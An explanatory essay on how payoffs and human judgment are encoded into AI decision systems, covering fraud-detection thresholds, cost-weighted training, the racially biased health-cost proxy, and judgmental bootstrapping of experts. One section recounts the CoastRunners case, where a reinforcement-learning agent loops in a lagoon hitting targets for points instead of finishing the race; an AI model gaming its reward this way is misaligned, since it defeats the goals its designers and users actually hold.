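# Learning human judgment from decision data and automating the evaluation of payoffs

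## Prediction, judgment and payoffs

Economists who study artificial intelligence often divide a decision into two parts, prediction and judgment. Prediction means using available information to estimate something unknown, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment means working out what each action is worth in each possible situation, such as how much harm it does to let a fraud through or to turn away an honest customer. Machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data, has made prediction inexpensive. Machines now also do some of the judgment, which for a while seemed likely to stay with people. This raises the questions of how machines learn to judge and whose judgment they apply.

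The division between prediction and judgment comes from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto. *Prediction Machines* (2018), their book for business readers, explains it with the example of an umbrella. Knowing the chance of rain does not help someone who has no idea how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella. Judgment here means only the values a person attaches to outcomes, which is much narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which can include wisdom and good character.

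### A decision in symbols

The formal version is a book chapter, which the authors had in circulation by 2018. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, begin with the standard set-up. A person picks an action x from a set of possible actions X. How well it turns out also depends on the state of the world, θ, which the person does not know when choosing. The payoff function u(x, θ) gives the value of every action in every state. Prediction comes in as a signal s, which changes the person's beliefs about the state from F(θ) to F(θ|s). The person then takes the action with the highest average payoff under the new beliefs:

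max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s)

Computer scientists call much the same thing a reward function, which is a payoff function in a form that a machine can be trained or programmed to maximize.

Textbook decision theory takes the payoff function u as known. It deals at length with how to use a noisy signal but hardly at all with how the decision maker learned the payoffs. The Toronto paper models that learning. In the model, nobody knows the payoff of a risky action in a given state until they have thought about it, and thinking takes time. Each period of thought has some chance of revealing the payoff. If it fails, the person can think for another period or act without knowing. The person has to do this separately for each state, because knowing what an action is worth in one state does not settle what it is worth in another. The paper calls this time-consuming process "judgment", and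 most of the paper works out when it is worthwhile and when people can program the result into a machine.

In one of the chapter's examples, a machine predicts from a scan of a patient's liver that a mass has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To decide on a biopsy, somebody still has to know six payoffs that the scan does not contain, which are the values of doing a biopsy and of doing nothing in each of the three cases.

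In the baseline model, prediction has no value without judgment. A decision maker who learns the true state but doesn't know the risky action's payoff in that state chooses the safe default, just as they would have without the prediction. This result is not general, because it assumes that the safe action looks best to someone who knows nothing.

### The fraud example, with numbers

The chapter's main illustration is the card payment. The bank can approve or refuse, and the payment is either legitimate or fraudulent. If the bank were certain which, it would only need to know that approving is better in one case and refusing better in the other. Once there is doubt, it needs to know by how much. The authors give no figures, so suppose that refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 and approving a fraudulent one costs $180, each measured against the right action in the same state:

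| | Payment is legitimate | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | −180 |
| Refuse | −20 | 0 |

Write p for the probability of fraud. Approving costs 180p on average, and refusing costs 20(1 − p). Refusing is the cheaper choice when 180p > 20(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > 20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of both mistakes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a broader version in which correct decisions can also carry costs and benefits. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that a classifier that ignores costs in effect uses a 50% threshold, which is right only when the two mistakes are equally costly. With the figures above, a bank using that threshold would approve a payment with a 40% chance of fraud, accepting an expected loss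 of $72 to avoid one of $12.

Elkan also shows that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision. Costs of $2 and $18 would give the same 10% line. So for this one choice, the bank only has to judge that a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent. Without a predictor, the bank does best to approve them all and lose 50 × $180 = $9,000, because refusing them all would cost 950 × $20 = $19,000. With a predictor that flags 100 payments, 40 of them fraudulent, the bank can refuse those 100 and approve the other 900, which include 10 frauds. It then loses 60 × $20 = $1,200 on false alarms and 10 × $180 = $1,800 on missed frauds. The total loss is $3,000, so the predictor saves the bank $6,000.

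Now suppose a false alarm costs the bank $180 rather than $20, because customers whose cards are declined at the till tend to leave. The threshold rises to 50%, and the suspicious group, at 40%, falls below it. The bank should then approve everything and lose $9,000, as it did before it bought the predictor. The predictor is as accurate as before but is now worth nothing. Better prediction makes p more accurate, but the bank still has to work out what a false alarm and a missed fraud each cost.

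In practice modelers tend to fill in these numbers themselves, and they don't agree. Elkan's own table for card payments charges $20 for refusing a legitimate payment, because it annoys the customer, and credits $20 for refusing a fraudulent one, because that may prevent further fraud and help to catch a criminal. Approving a fraud costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. On a payment of 1,000 this puts the threshold at about 3.8%. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, use a simpler table. Stopping a payment costs a fixed handling fee, whether or not it is fraud, and missing a fraud costs the amount. With their example fee of €10, the threshold on a payment of 1,000 is 1%. A payment of that size with a 2% chance of fraud would therefore go through under Elkan's table but be blocked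 under the other. The tables differ almost entirely in what the modelers thought worth counting. Höppner and colleagues call theirs a reasonable assumption and note that a bank could add a cost for the friction that cardholders experience.

*SecureBank* (2025), a paper on the design of secure banking systems, sets the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the cost of a missed fraud at 50, and describes these values as an experimental assumption rather than an estimate for banks in general. On its validation data, the chosen threshold produced 34 false alarms and 13 missed frauds, for a total cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. Missed frauds account for 650 of that total, so the result depends mostly on the assumed cost of 50.

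### The assumption that only people can judge

*Prediction Machines* says that prediction machines do not provide judgment and that "only humans do", because only humans can express how much they value the results of different actions. In the chapter, Agrawal and colleagues give a more careful reason. They write that, apart from some rudimentary experimentation in closed environments, no AI at the time could "impute a utility function that resides with humans". They therefore assume that finding out payoffs takes human understanding and "is not a prediction problem".

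In the same chapter, the authors argue that self-driving cars became possible because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation once a machine can recognize the situation. Somebody already knew the right action and could program it in. The authors thus concede that a machine can store and apply judgment after a person has exercised it. The assumption still rules out a machine that finds the payoffs for itself. The authors admit in their conclusion that they have not modeled how judgment is encoded, and leave this for later work.

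In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, published in the same volume as the chapter, the Columbia University economist Andrea Prat (2019) agrees with the chapter's main point. Almost all economists, computer scientists and decision scientists assume that the payoff function is known, which Prat calls "highly unrealistic". He finds the fraud example convincing because it is far from obvious what a wrongly refused payment costs a bank in the long run. He adds an example from university admissions. An algorithm trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades fairly well, but the university wants graduates who will add to its reputation and finances over decades, and nobody is sure how grades relate to that. Prat concludes that judgment is an "intrinsically different problem" that big data analysis cannot solve, and recommends theory-driven studies of the past or qualitative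 research instead.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the admissions example combines two difficulties. How students with high grades turn out thirty years later is a factual question that data can help answer, though slowly and awkwardly. How much the university should value an ethical graduate compared with a rich one is a value judgment that outcome data can't settle. The bank's $20 figure also combines fact and value. Customer records could show how many people stop using a card after a false alarm, but not how much the bank should care about embarrassing a customer who stays. Statistical methods could always address the factual part, and the harder test of the 2018 assumption is whether a machine can also learn the value judgments.

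Prat adds that people respond to the decision rule itself, as when fraudsters adjust to a bank's new system or applicants adjust to what an admissions office rewards. Estimating a rule's value therefore requires guessing how people will adapt to it, and there are no data on their responses until the rule is in use.

### Five ways to hand judgment over

Five main methods that have spread since 2018 put the assumption in question, although some of them are older than the book. A firm can write down the payoffs in advance, so that someone at the bank enters 20 and 180 and the software does the arithmetic. It can copy past decisions by fitting a statistical model to what its fraud analysts approved and refused, then using the model in their place. It can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the payoffs that would explain people's behavior, so that an analyst who starts refusing transactions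 at a 10% chance of fraud appears to consider a missed fraud nine times as bad as a false alarm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to score outputs as those people would, and further training pushes the system toward high-scoring outputs. People can also write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for an AI model to apply to each case.

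All five methods begin with something people wrote, chose or said, so in that respect the payoffs still "reside with humans". But the methods challenge the claim that an AI cannot impute those payoffs, and with it the idea that a person has to do the laborious thinking afresh each time.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish "opportunity judgment", the ability to notice that something could be improved, from "payoff judgment", the ability to know which action to take in a given state. Payoff judgment is close to their earlier concept of judgment. They find that opportunity judgment always becomes more valuable as cognitive tools improve, while payoff judgment may not.

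Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, go much further. They argue that AI agents "increasingly internalize" the capacities that these models reserve for humans, and will soon be able to work out the best action in new situations by simulating the consequences. This is a premise of their model and partly a forecast, not something they measured. They also argue that people will still have a large job in verification. A manager may recognize good work but be unable to turn that knowledge into a measure that a machine can apply, and a manager who can check one agent's output does not have time to check a hundred.

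### Copying a choice, estimating payoffs, setting them

"The machine decides as our analyst would", "the machine has our values" and "the machine may decide" are three separate claims, though it is easy to slide from one to the next. The fraud example shows where one can be true without the others.

Suppose the analyst refuses every payment with a fraud probability above 10%. A model that copies these choices learns only that threshold. If the cost of a missed fraud then rises from $180 to $380, the threshold should drop to 20/(20 + 380) = 5%, but the model will keep using 10% because it contains no costs to update. A system that estimates the payoffs behind the choices can recalculate the threshold with the new cost.

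Neither system determines whether $20 was the right cost for a false alarm. The analyst may have counted the lost fee and the phone call but left out the scene at the till. If the head of customer service believes that a false alarm costs $60, the original line moves from 10% to 60/(60 + 180) = 25%, and the fraud department may well object. Someone needs the authority to decide between them, and we can't learn who that is by collecting more records of past refusals.

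Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, draws a similar distinction. Jev is a commercial model built to make small structured decisions very cheaply, and Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Huddersfield, asks what happens in organizations when checking things against criteria costs almost nothing. He separates this checking from deciding which grounds matter (his broader use of "judgement") and from authorization, in which somebody with the right to do so decides that the grounds are good enough to act on. Checking can become cheaper without the other two becoming cheaper: "Cheap application of criteria is different from cheap determination of appropriate criteria." For example, a model can confirm that ten thousand contracts contain a certain clause when nobody has shown that the clause is the thing to worry about. Hill's paper is conceptual and offers no data, but the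 distinction doesn't depend on data.

He also observes that a threshold can shift power without changing the organization chart. If software approves every payment below 10% and sends only the others to a manager, the manager may be formally responsible for all of them but never see most of them. Hill draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish real authority, meaning effective power over a decision, from the formal right to make it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *From prediction to transformation*, expect that extremely accurate predictions alone can also change who decides, because decision rights move to wherever judgment is still needed. By the same reasoning, if the software also holds the payoffs, whoever can change the 20 and the 180 has the real authority over card payments.

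## Writing payoffs down in advance

The most direct way to hand judgment to a machine is to write the payoffs down before the cases arrive. In *How AI Will Change the Way We Make Decisions*, a 2017 Harvard Business Review article, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb called this work "reward function engineering". The engineer decides how much each action is worth, given what the machine can predict. If there are few combinations of actions and situations, the engineer can program all the payoffs beforehand and let the machine act alone. If there are too many, a person has to wait for each prediction and then work out the payoffs.

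Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that a machine acting alone needs an instruction for every prediction it might make. This is easiest in closed surroundings, where few unexpected situations arise. Their examples include floor-cleaning robots and the mining company Rio Tinto's driverless trucks at remote sites in Australia. Public roads are much harder. According to *Predicting Judgment*, a chapter of *Prediction Machines*, driving involves thousands of related decisions, and people cannot practically code their judgment about all of them. The chapter adds that the self-driving car company Waymo had to teach its cars to avoid sudden stops because passengers dislike them. An engineer who thought only about collisions and travel time would have left passenger comfort out of the payoffs.

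Some payoffs also depend on things that are hard to put in a table. When a scan shows a possible tumor, the probability at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile depends on the patient's age and medical history, which a program can use, and on the doctor's sense of the patient's personality and preferences, which Agrawal and colleagues think can't be fully codified. In their chapter on complexity, they speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, because people already know what to do in them, and the rarest, where nobody can improve on a standard default. People would still handle the situations in between.

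### Why the machine's errors matter

The 2017 article says a reward function engineer has to understand both the organization's needs and the machine's capabilities. For example, an engineer who sets payoffs for a fraud detector needs to know how often it is wrong and which customers it is wrong about.

Suppose a false alarm costs the bank $10 when the customer is at home and $60 when the customer is traveling abroad. If travelers make 20% of legitimate payments, a false alarm costs $20 on average, as in the fraud example. But foreign purchases look suspicious, so travelers might account for half of the legitimate payments that the detector scores as doubtful. A false alarm among those payments then costs $35 on average, and the threshold for refusing them should be 35/(35 + 180) = 16%, not 10%. Two thresholds would be better still, 5% for customers at home and 25% for travelers. An engineer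 who knew the bank's customers but not the detector's errors would have no reason to make this change.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a choice between a risky action, which pays R in a good state and r in a bad one, and a safe action, which always pays S. If a prediction that the state is good is correct with probability a, the risky action is worth taking when aR + (1 − a)r > S. A designer may be able to make the machine predict good states more often, but those predictions will then be wrong more often. The paper finds that, when the gap between R and r is small enough, people who are better at spotting hidden costs should get the machine that predicts good states more often but less reliably, because they will sometimes choose the safe action anyway. A machine that acts alone on payoffs fixed in advance lacks this safeguard,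 which seems a good reason to require it to be more reliable.

### The CoastRunners boat

A well-known example of a badly written reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an experiment in which a program played the game using reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as it could. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race.

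The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

The learning worked well, since the program found a way to score higher than it would have by finishing the course. A less capable program might never have discovered the lagoon. Better optimization can therefore make a mistake in the reward more damaging. The 2017 article warns of the same problem in firms, where a machine may pursue one measure of success at the expense of the organization's wider goals.

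DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based", which means that every position has a value and the program earns the difference when it moves from one position to another. A boat that earns 5 points by moving forward would then lose them by going back, so a full circle would earn nothing (ignoring any discount on later rewards). This is only a partial repair, because somebody still has to describe the final goal correctly. OpenAI notes that this is often difficult or infeasible, and that developers frequently settle for "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Its suggested alternatives include learning from human demonstrations and feedback.

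### Rules taken from experts

Firms were writing down their employees' judgment long before machine learning became common. In the 1980s, American Express and the software company Inference Corporation developed a program called the Authorizer's Assistant. The American Express charge card had no preset spending limit, so employees called authorizers decided whether to allow unusual purchases. The developers asked experienced authorizers how they made these decisions and turned the answers into if-then rules. The program used these rules to recommend approving or refusing a purchase, and an authorizer made the final decision.

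Rules like these usually mix prediction with judgment. For example, a bank might have a rule that approves a large purchase if the customer has paid promptly for ten years. The rule combines a prediction that such customers rarely default with a judgment that offending them would be expensive. If that judgment changes, the bank has no cost figure to update, just as it wouldn't with a model that copies an analyst's choices. Someone has to find the rules that depended on the old judgment.

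Experts may also disagree. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had a system called XCON, which chose components for customers' orders and eventually contained about 2,500 rules. The experts who supplied the rules sometimes disagreed about the best configuration, and settling those disagreements improved the computers. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. But configuring computers is a fairly closed problem. Agrawal and colleagues recount that by the 1980s it had become clear that rule-based systems could not handle the complexity of many other settings, and much of the funding for AI research disappeared.

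### Cost as a proxy for health needs

A badly chosen proxy can do harm even when the machine predicts it accurately. Many US health systems use software to select patients for care-management programs, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Science). The programs were for patients with the greatest health needs, but the software ranked patients by their predicted cost of care and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrollment.

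The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the white patients' 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. The researchers estimated that giving equally sick patients equal priority would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

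They then trained new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost. Using this target cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

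The software did not use race as an input, and nobody had to enter a lower payoff for treating a Black patient. The judgment was in choosing cost as the target, because ranking patients by cost means treating those who will cost more as if they need more help. Moving the cutoff would have changed how many patients got help without correcting their order.

### Weights in training or a threshold afterward

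A bank that measures the right things and agrees on their costs still has to decide where in the system to put those costs. It can build them into training, so that errors on fraudulent payments count for more while the model learns. Or it can train the model only to estimate the probability of fraud, then use the costs to set a threshold. The second method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the payments rated at 10% are fraudulent. Gans (2026) asks which method is better in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*.

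Training a model means reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A common choice is the log loss. If the model gives a payment probability p of being fraudulent, the loss is −log p when it is fraudulent and −log(1 − p) when it is legitimate. On average, this loss is lowest when p is the true probability. Weighted training multiplies the first loss by w₁ and the second by w₀. For a payment whose true probability of fraud is q, the score with the lowest average loss is then

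s(q) = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With costs of $180 for a missed fraud and $20 for a false alarm, the weights are 9 to 1. A payment with a 10% chance of fraud gets a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 50%, and one with a 40% chance gets 86%. So a bank that refuses every payment scoring above 50% refuses exactly those with more than a 10% chance of fraud. It would make the same decisions with unweighted probabilities and a 10% threshold, as long as the model learns the same things under both designs.

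### What weighted training can lose

In practice, changing the loss also changes what the model learns. Data and computing power are limited, and developers usually add penalties for complexity that pull predictions toward the average. Gans represents these limits as a cost of learning. In his model, training produces the distribution of probabilities Q that minimizes

E[H(Q)] + C(Q)

Here H(q) is the lowest average loss attainable on a payment with probability q, and C(Q) is the penalty for telling payments apart well enough to produce the distribution Q. For the log loss, H is low near 0 and 1, where the outcome is almost certain, and higher in between. The more sharply H curves, the more the loss falls when training moves probabilities away from their average. If weighting flattens the curve, some distinctions no longer reduce the loss by more than they add to the penalty, and the model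 does not learn them.

In the fraud example, the model picked out 100 payments, of which 40 were fraudulent, and saved the bank $6,000 per 1,000 payments. Suppose that weighted training produces a model that separates fraudulent from legitimate payments less well, so that its 100 suspicious payments include only 20 frauds and the other 900 include 30. The bank loses 80 × $20 = $1,600 on false alarms and 30 × $180 = $5,400 on missed frauds, so the model saves only $2,000. If just 9 of the 100 suspicious payments are fraudulent, their risk is below the 10% threshold and the model saves nothing. Adjusting the threshold won't recover the lost savings, because the model no longer separates the payments well enough.

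Gans's first theorem gives conditions under which weighted training can never yield the more informative model:

- Training has to work like the minimization above.
- Weighting has to reduce the benefit of more informative probabilities. Formally, the weighted H minus the unweighted H must be convex, meaning that it curves upward.
- One of the two models has to be at least as informative as the other overall. This can fail if one is better at separating low-risk payments and the other at separating high-risk ones.

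The proof uses the fact that each model is optimal for its own loss, so swapping the two cannot improve either total. This gives two inequalities, and adding them cancels the learning costs. If the weighted model were more informative, the remaining inequality would contradict the second condition.

The second theorem is that, under the same conditions, unweighted training followed by the best decision rule is at least as good as weighted training for every decision about a yes-or-no outcome, whatever the payoffs. Economists call this weak dominance because the two methods may tie. It holds because more informative probabilities never hurt someone who can choose freely how to act on them. A bank that uses unweighted training can also change its threshold without retraining the model if the cost of a false alarm rises from $20 to $60. Gans extends the argument to RLHF.

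Gans builds on a 2025 study by David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx, which found the problem in trained models. According to Gans, they showed that a model trained without weights and adjusted afterward can do better than a weighted one, even on the weighted measure that the weighted model was trained to improve. They explain that weighting reduces the incentive to learn over part of the range of probabilities. This finding is probably more persuasive to a firm choosing between the methods than the theorems, whose conditions are hard to check.

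### Weights above 1

The second condition, in particular, is easy to violate. Gans shows that for the weighted log loss it holds only if neither weight is above 1, and developers often use a weight above 1 for the costlier error. Weighting multiplies the curvature of H, and so the benefit of sharper probabilities, by

ρ(q) = w₀w₁ / ((1 − q)w₀ + qw₁)

The table shows this multiplier for three pairs of weights, all in the ratio 9 to 1.

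| Weights (fraud, legitimate) | At q = 1% | At q = 10% | At q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1/9 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 9 and 1 | 8.33 | 5.00 | 2.14 |

All three pairs of weights give the same score to a payment with a given probability of fraud, but only the first meets the condition. With weights of 9 and 1, the multiplier is above 1 for every uncertain payment, so weighted training may well produce the more informative model. With 1.8 and 0.2, the multiplier is above 1 for payments below the bank's 10% threshold and below 1 for those above it, so the theorem does not apply.

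Gans recommends fixing the overall scale of the loss before comparing methods, because multiplying the loss by nine has the same effect as dividing the cost of learning by nine. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of weighting, but it doesn't help a developer who already uses weights of 9 and 1 and wants to know whether to stop using them.

Such a developer can train the model with and without weighting and compare the two. Gans proposes a test on the calibrated probabilities. For each cutoff k, the test averages the amount by which each case's probability exceeds k, counting zero if it doesn't. If weighting has made the model less informative in the way the theory predicts, the weighted model's average will be no higher than the unweighted model's at any cutoff. If each model has the higher average at some cutoffs, the theory does not describe that situation.

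### When people find probabilities hard to use

The second theorem also assumes that applying the threshold takes no effort. This is reasonable for software but less so for people. Gans cites a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received probabilities from an AI system and knew these were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Gans suggests that probabilities take effort to process, though distrust of the machine could produce the same behavior.

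In his model of this problem, a user can ignore a tool and rely on the average risk, or use its output as it comes and pay a cost in attention. The cost is λ times the mutual information between the prediction and the outcome, which measures how much the prediction reduces uncertainty on average. Write ΔI for the decision value lost through weighted training and ΔMI for the information that the user no longer has to process. The third theorem says that, if λ is low enough for both tools to be worth using, weighted training is better when

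λ > ΔI / ΔMI

For example, the sharper of the two fraud models saves $6 per payment and carries about 0.110 bits of information per payment, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. The blurrier one saves $2 and carries about 0.024 bits. So ΔI is $4, ΔMI is about 0.086 bits, and the ratio is about $47 per bit. If attention costs less than that, an analyst does better with the sharper model. Between $47 and $55, either is worth using, but the blurrier one is better. Between $55 and $82, only the blurrier one is worth using. Above $82, neither is worth using.

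This reversal occurs only if users cannot simplify the output themselves. If they could do so without effort, they could turn the sharper model's output into the blurrier one's, so they would never be worse off with the sharper model. Gans therefore notes that a designer can often train the model without weights and then show users risk categories or a recommended action.

Mutual information, which economists write as I(Y; Q), also seems an odd measure of effort. It depends on how much the output reveals about fraud, not on how easy the output is to read. A red light on the 100 suspicious payments would carry the same 0.110 bits as the figure "40%", so the formula assigns both the same effort, though most people would find the light easier to read. The theorem therefore supports simple displays more strongly than it supports weighted training.

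*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) looks for a way to train AI systems to simplify predictions without removing anything that would change the decision. The paper proves that no reward scheme can achieve this in general with a single system, so it uses two. The first system groups the possible outcomes, and the second may split the groups further. Both get more reward for simpler groupings. But if the finer grouping would lead to a different action, the second system's reward goes up and the first's goes down. The first system therefore does best by leaving out only details that don't affect the decision, and in equilibrium the second repeats the first's grouping.

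### Why the most accurate model may not be the best one

People also bring information of their own. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, treat an AI prediction as one part of a "composite experiment" that also includes human checking and the output of other statistical models. They find that training for the highest overall accuracy is generally not optimal, and that small changes in economic conditions can abruptly change the best way to train.

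A less accurate model can be more useful to a firm if its staff can correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a firm has 200 cases, and its staff can easily check 100 of them but know nothing useful about the others. Model A is right on 95 of the checkable cases and 70 of the others, for a total of 165. Model B is right on 75 and 85, for a total of 160. Model A is more accurate by itself. But if the staff correct every mistake in the checkable cases, the firm gets 170 right answers with model A and 185 with model B, because model B makes fewer mistakes in the cases the staff can't check.

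This example assumes that the staff check equally carefully whichever model they have, which may not be true. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey discusses a firm that lets an AI system overrule a biased hiring manager, and warns that the manager may lose motivation.

Bryan and Gans's result doesn't conflict with the advice to train without weights, because that advice covers a narrower case. Gans states that his second theorem applies when the model's output is the decision maker's only information about the outcome. If the decision maker has other information, a model that is more informative overall may be less informative in the cases where that other information doesn't help. Unweighted training is then guaranteed to be at least as good as weighted training only if its advantage holds for each possible value of the other information.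 A bank whose software decides alone can use the theorem, but a bank whose analysts call customers before refusing a payment would have to train and test its model together with those calls.

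## Copying the decisions experts have made

Experts who can't put their payoffs into a table have usually left a record of what they decided. A factory manager, for example, repeatedly decides how much to produce and how many people to employ. One way to automate these decisions is to estimate the costs of overtime, layoffs and unsold stock, then calculate the cheapest plan. In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, Bowman (1963) instead estimated the coefficients of a planning rule from managers' past decisions.

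Bowman theorized that managers decide well on average but erratically, so a rule that reproduces their average behavior should outperform them. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, tested this at an electronics firm. When the manager knew little about future sales, a plan based on average past behavior did considerably better than the manager's actual first plan.

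### From past decisions to a formula

Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated way of resampling data.) Suppose a bank wants to copy a fraud analyst. It collects several hundred payments that the analyst has rated for suspicion from 0 to 100. For each payment it also records the cues, meaning the facts the analyst could see, such as the amount, the country and how long the customer has held the card. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings. The result might be

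rating = 10 + 4 × (amount in hundreds of dollars) + 20 (if abroad) − 2 × (years as a customer)

The bank can now rate new payments without the analyst. A $1,000 payment abroad by a customer of five years gets a rating of 10 + 40 + 20 − 10 = 60. The bank never needs to know which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

A formula that copies a clinician's ratings can be more accurate than the clinician because it always gives identical cases the same rating. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explains that a clinician "has his days". Bored, tired or distracted clinicians rate identical cases differently, and these random differences can only make them less accurate.

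Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had seen the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and had rated the patients from least to most psychotic. The patients had already been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between ratings and diagnoses. It averaged 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the models of them. The improvement was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinician they were based on. Even when Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the models were more accurate than their clinicians.

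### The lens model equation

A formula can remove the expert's random errors, but it can also remove knowledge. The lens model equation, which psychologists worked out in 1964 from Egon Brunswik's theory of perception, separates the two effects. It uses two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the expert's judgments:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcome.
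- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. The "e" stands for environment.
- Rs is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the best linear prediction of them. The "s" stands for subject. Researchers usually read Rs as consistency, although an expert who steadily applies a nonlinear rule will also have a lower Rs.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the expert weights the cues much as the outcome does.
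- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judgments that the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert knows something useful that the cues omit, or combines the cues in a useful nonlinear way.

The model of the expert applies the linear rule without deviation, so its accuracy is simply G·Re.

If an expert has G = 0.8, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.75 and C = 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42, and the model's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If C is 0.4 instead, the second part of the equation adds 0.4 × 0.714 × 0.661 = 0.19, which raises the expert's accuracy to about 0.61, while the model's stays at 0.56. For these values of G, Re and Rs, the two are equally accurate when C is about 0.30.

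Goldberg's clinicians had averages of G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The linear part of their judgment contributed about 0.24 to their accuracy, and the rest contributed about 0.05. Replacing the clinicians with linear models of their judgment lost the 0.05 but gained 0.07 from perfect consistency, so the improvement was small.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. The pooled rating had an accuracy of 0.35, and a model of it had 0.33. Averaging had already canceled most of the random error (Rs rose to 0.89), so there was little left for the model to remove. A firm that can afford several opinions on every case may do better by pooling them than by modeling one expert.

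### How often the copy wins

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the 2007 version, people's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of models of their judgments averaged 0.64. The models had the largest advantage when the outcome was predictable and the people were inconsistent or inexperienced. The 0.64 comes from multiplying G by Re, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that a real test requires new cases.

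Most of these tasks were done in laboratories, often with only two or three cues, and firms are usually more interested in copying experts than students. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices, so a linear copy of an expert tends to leave out more than a linear copy of a novice. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 52 tasks closer to real decisions. Models improved on novices' accuracy by 0.12 but on experts' by only 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10, which is compatible with no improvement. In a smaller set of tasks, correcting for measurement error and similar problems gave a much larger overall gain of 0.23, but a firm has to work with the measurements it has.

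For a firm, though, a model may only need to match the expert's accuracy. Goldberg points out that experts can do other work once someone has modeled them, so they would have to be substantially more accurate than their models to justify the cost of keeping them on the task.

### What the copy takes from the expert

If the model does better because it is consistent, any consistent formula might do as well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan took five data sets and gave the cues random weights, but kept each cue's direction, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favor. They made 10,000 such formulas for each data set and also tried weighting all the cues equally. The table shows the average correlations with the outcome.

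| Task | People | Models of them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
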